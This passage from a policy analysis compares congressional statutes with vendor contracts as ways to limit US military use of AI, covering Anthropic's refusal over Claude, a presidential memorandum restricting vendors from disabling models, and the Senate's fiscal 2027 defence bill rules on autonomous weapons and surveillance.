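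Anthropic's refusal prevented the Pentagon from using Claude, under a direct agreement, for the two purposes Anthropic objected to, but did not stop it from pursuing either purpose with another company's model. The refusal may have had more effect indirectly. The public backlash led OpenAI to add its clause on surveillance, and several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI within four months.

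Other suppliers will also have learned how a refusal can hurt them. The June presidential memorandum makes refusing riskier because, as Constantin reports, it bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval. A supplier that discovered a serious breach by the government might now need the government's permission to switch the model off.

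### What Congress has proposed

Amodei, Rozenshtein and Horowitz all wanted Congress to write at least some of the rules. Congress would most likely do so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets defence policy each year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. In it, the committee urges the department to use these weapons as much as possible but puts conditions on them.

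The draft uses the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The existing review of autonomous weapons would become a legal requirement, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

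The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the most useful provisions, because the debate over whether autonomous weapons are reliable enough lacks counts of such incidents. The draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would differ from Anthropic's weapons limit. A swarm that chose its own targets could be lawful if someone could watch it and call it off. It is less clear whether the rules would allow a drone designed to keep hunting for targets after jamming cuts its radio link, because nobody could supervise it then. If Congress meant the requirement literally, the law would prohibit that capability, which is one of the main military reasons for building such a drone. The requirement would be much weaker if a switch that works only while the link lasts were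 enough to meet it.

The draft does less about surveillance, and the Arms Control Association notes that it protects Americans from it less specifically than rival Democratic proposals do. The draft largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on June 8. Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each put forward a separate bill, as did Mark Kelly with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the committee took substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. It left out Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons as well as their launch.

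The committee's Republican majority accepted the Reed–Coons language into its draft, so rules on autonomous weapons have some support in both parties. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the act on June 4, after heated debates about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text, so the Senate's rules will become law only if the House accepts them.

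Congress was still working on the act on October 22, when the Center for American Progress urged it to include strong rules in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In an undated update, POGO, a group that monitors government spending, describes the act as "almost done". The act does not appear to have become law by early December, but Congress often finishes it that month.

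### Statute compared with contract

A statute has a stronger claim to democratic authority than a contract. It would meet Michael's standard for how rules should be made, and Luckey could not object that a company had made the policy. A contract has some democratic authority too, but voters may never see the terms their officials accepted.

A statute can also cover more models than a supplier's contract. Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude, but a law on autonomous weapons would apply to any company's model and to any the military built itself, so no supplier would lose business by supporting it. The defence act mainly governs the Pentagon, though. If it barred military agencies from analysing purchased location data, the FBI could still buy the same data, whereas a supplier can put the same restriction in its contract with every agency. Military AI laws are uncommon outside the United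 States too. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

Contracts are much easier to change than statutes, which helps whichever side wants the change. OpenAI announced tighter terms on surveillance three days after its first agreement, while the Senate committee's rules had not become law after almost six months. Because a statute is hard to repeal, it could outlast a defense secretary who disliked it. But Congress often lets presidents waive such rules, and Biden used a waiver to send cluster shells to Ukraine. A definition of autonomy that Congress writes in 2026 also may not fit the weapons of 2030 well.

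Statutory limits are easier to enforce on weapons than on surveillance. Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and order inspectors to investigate, and a weapons programme leaves budgets and test reports for them to examine. Someone whose movements the Pentagon has analysed will usually never find out. In 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was sure to intercept their communications. Anthropic got a hearing within weeks because it knew what the government had done to it and could afford the lawyers.

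A supplier that ran the model on its own servers might notice surveillance that no citizen could detect, which is a good reason to keep some limits in contracts even if Congress acts. A contract could require the supplier to report suspected breaches of the statute to an inspector general. This would use the supplier's knowledge without letting the supplier decide what the military may do.

Statutes are public, but the government blacked out whole sections of the AI companies' contracts before releasing them. The military's actions under a statute or a contract may still be secret. But members of the armed services committees can see classified records that a supplier has no right to see. If the Senate's rules had been in force in February, those records would have included the data and logic behind any target that an autonomous weapon selected in Iran.
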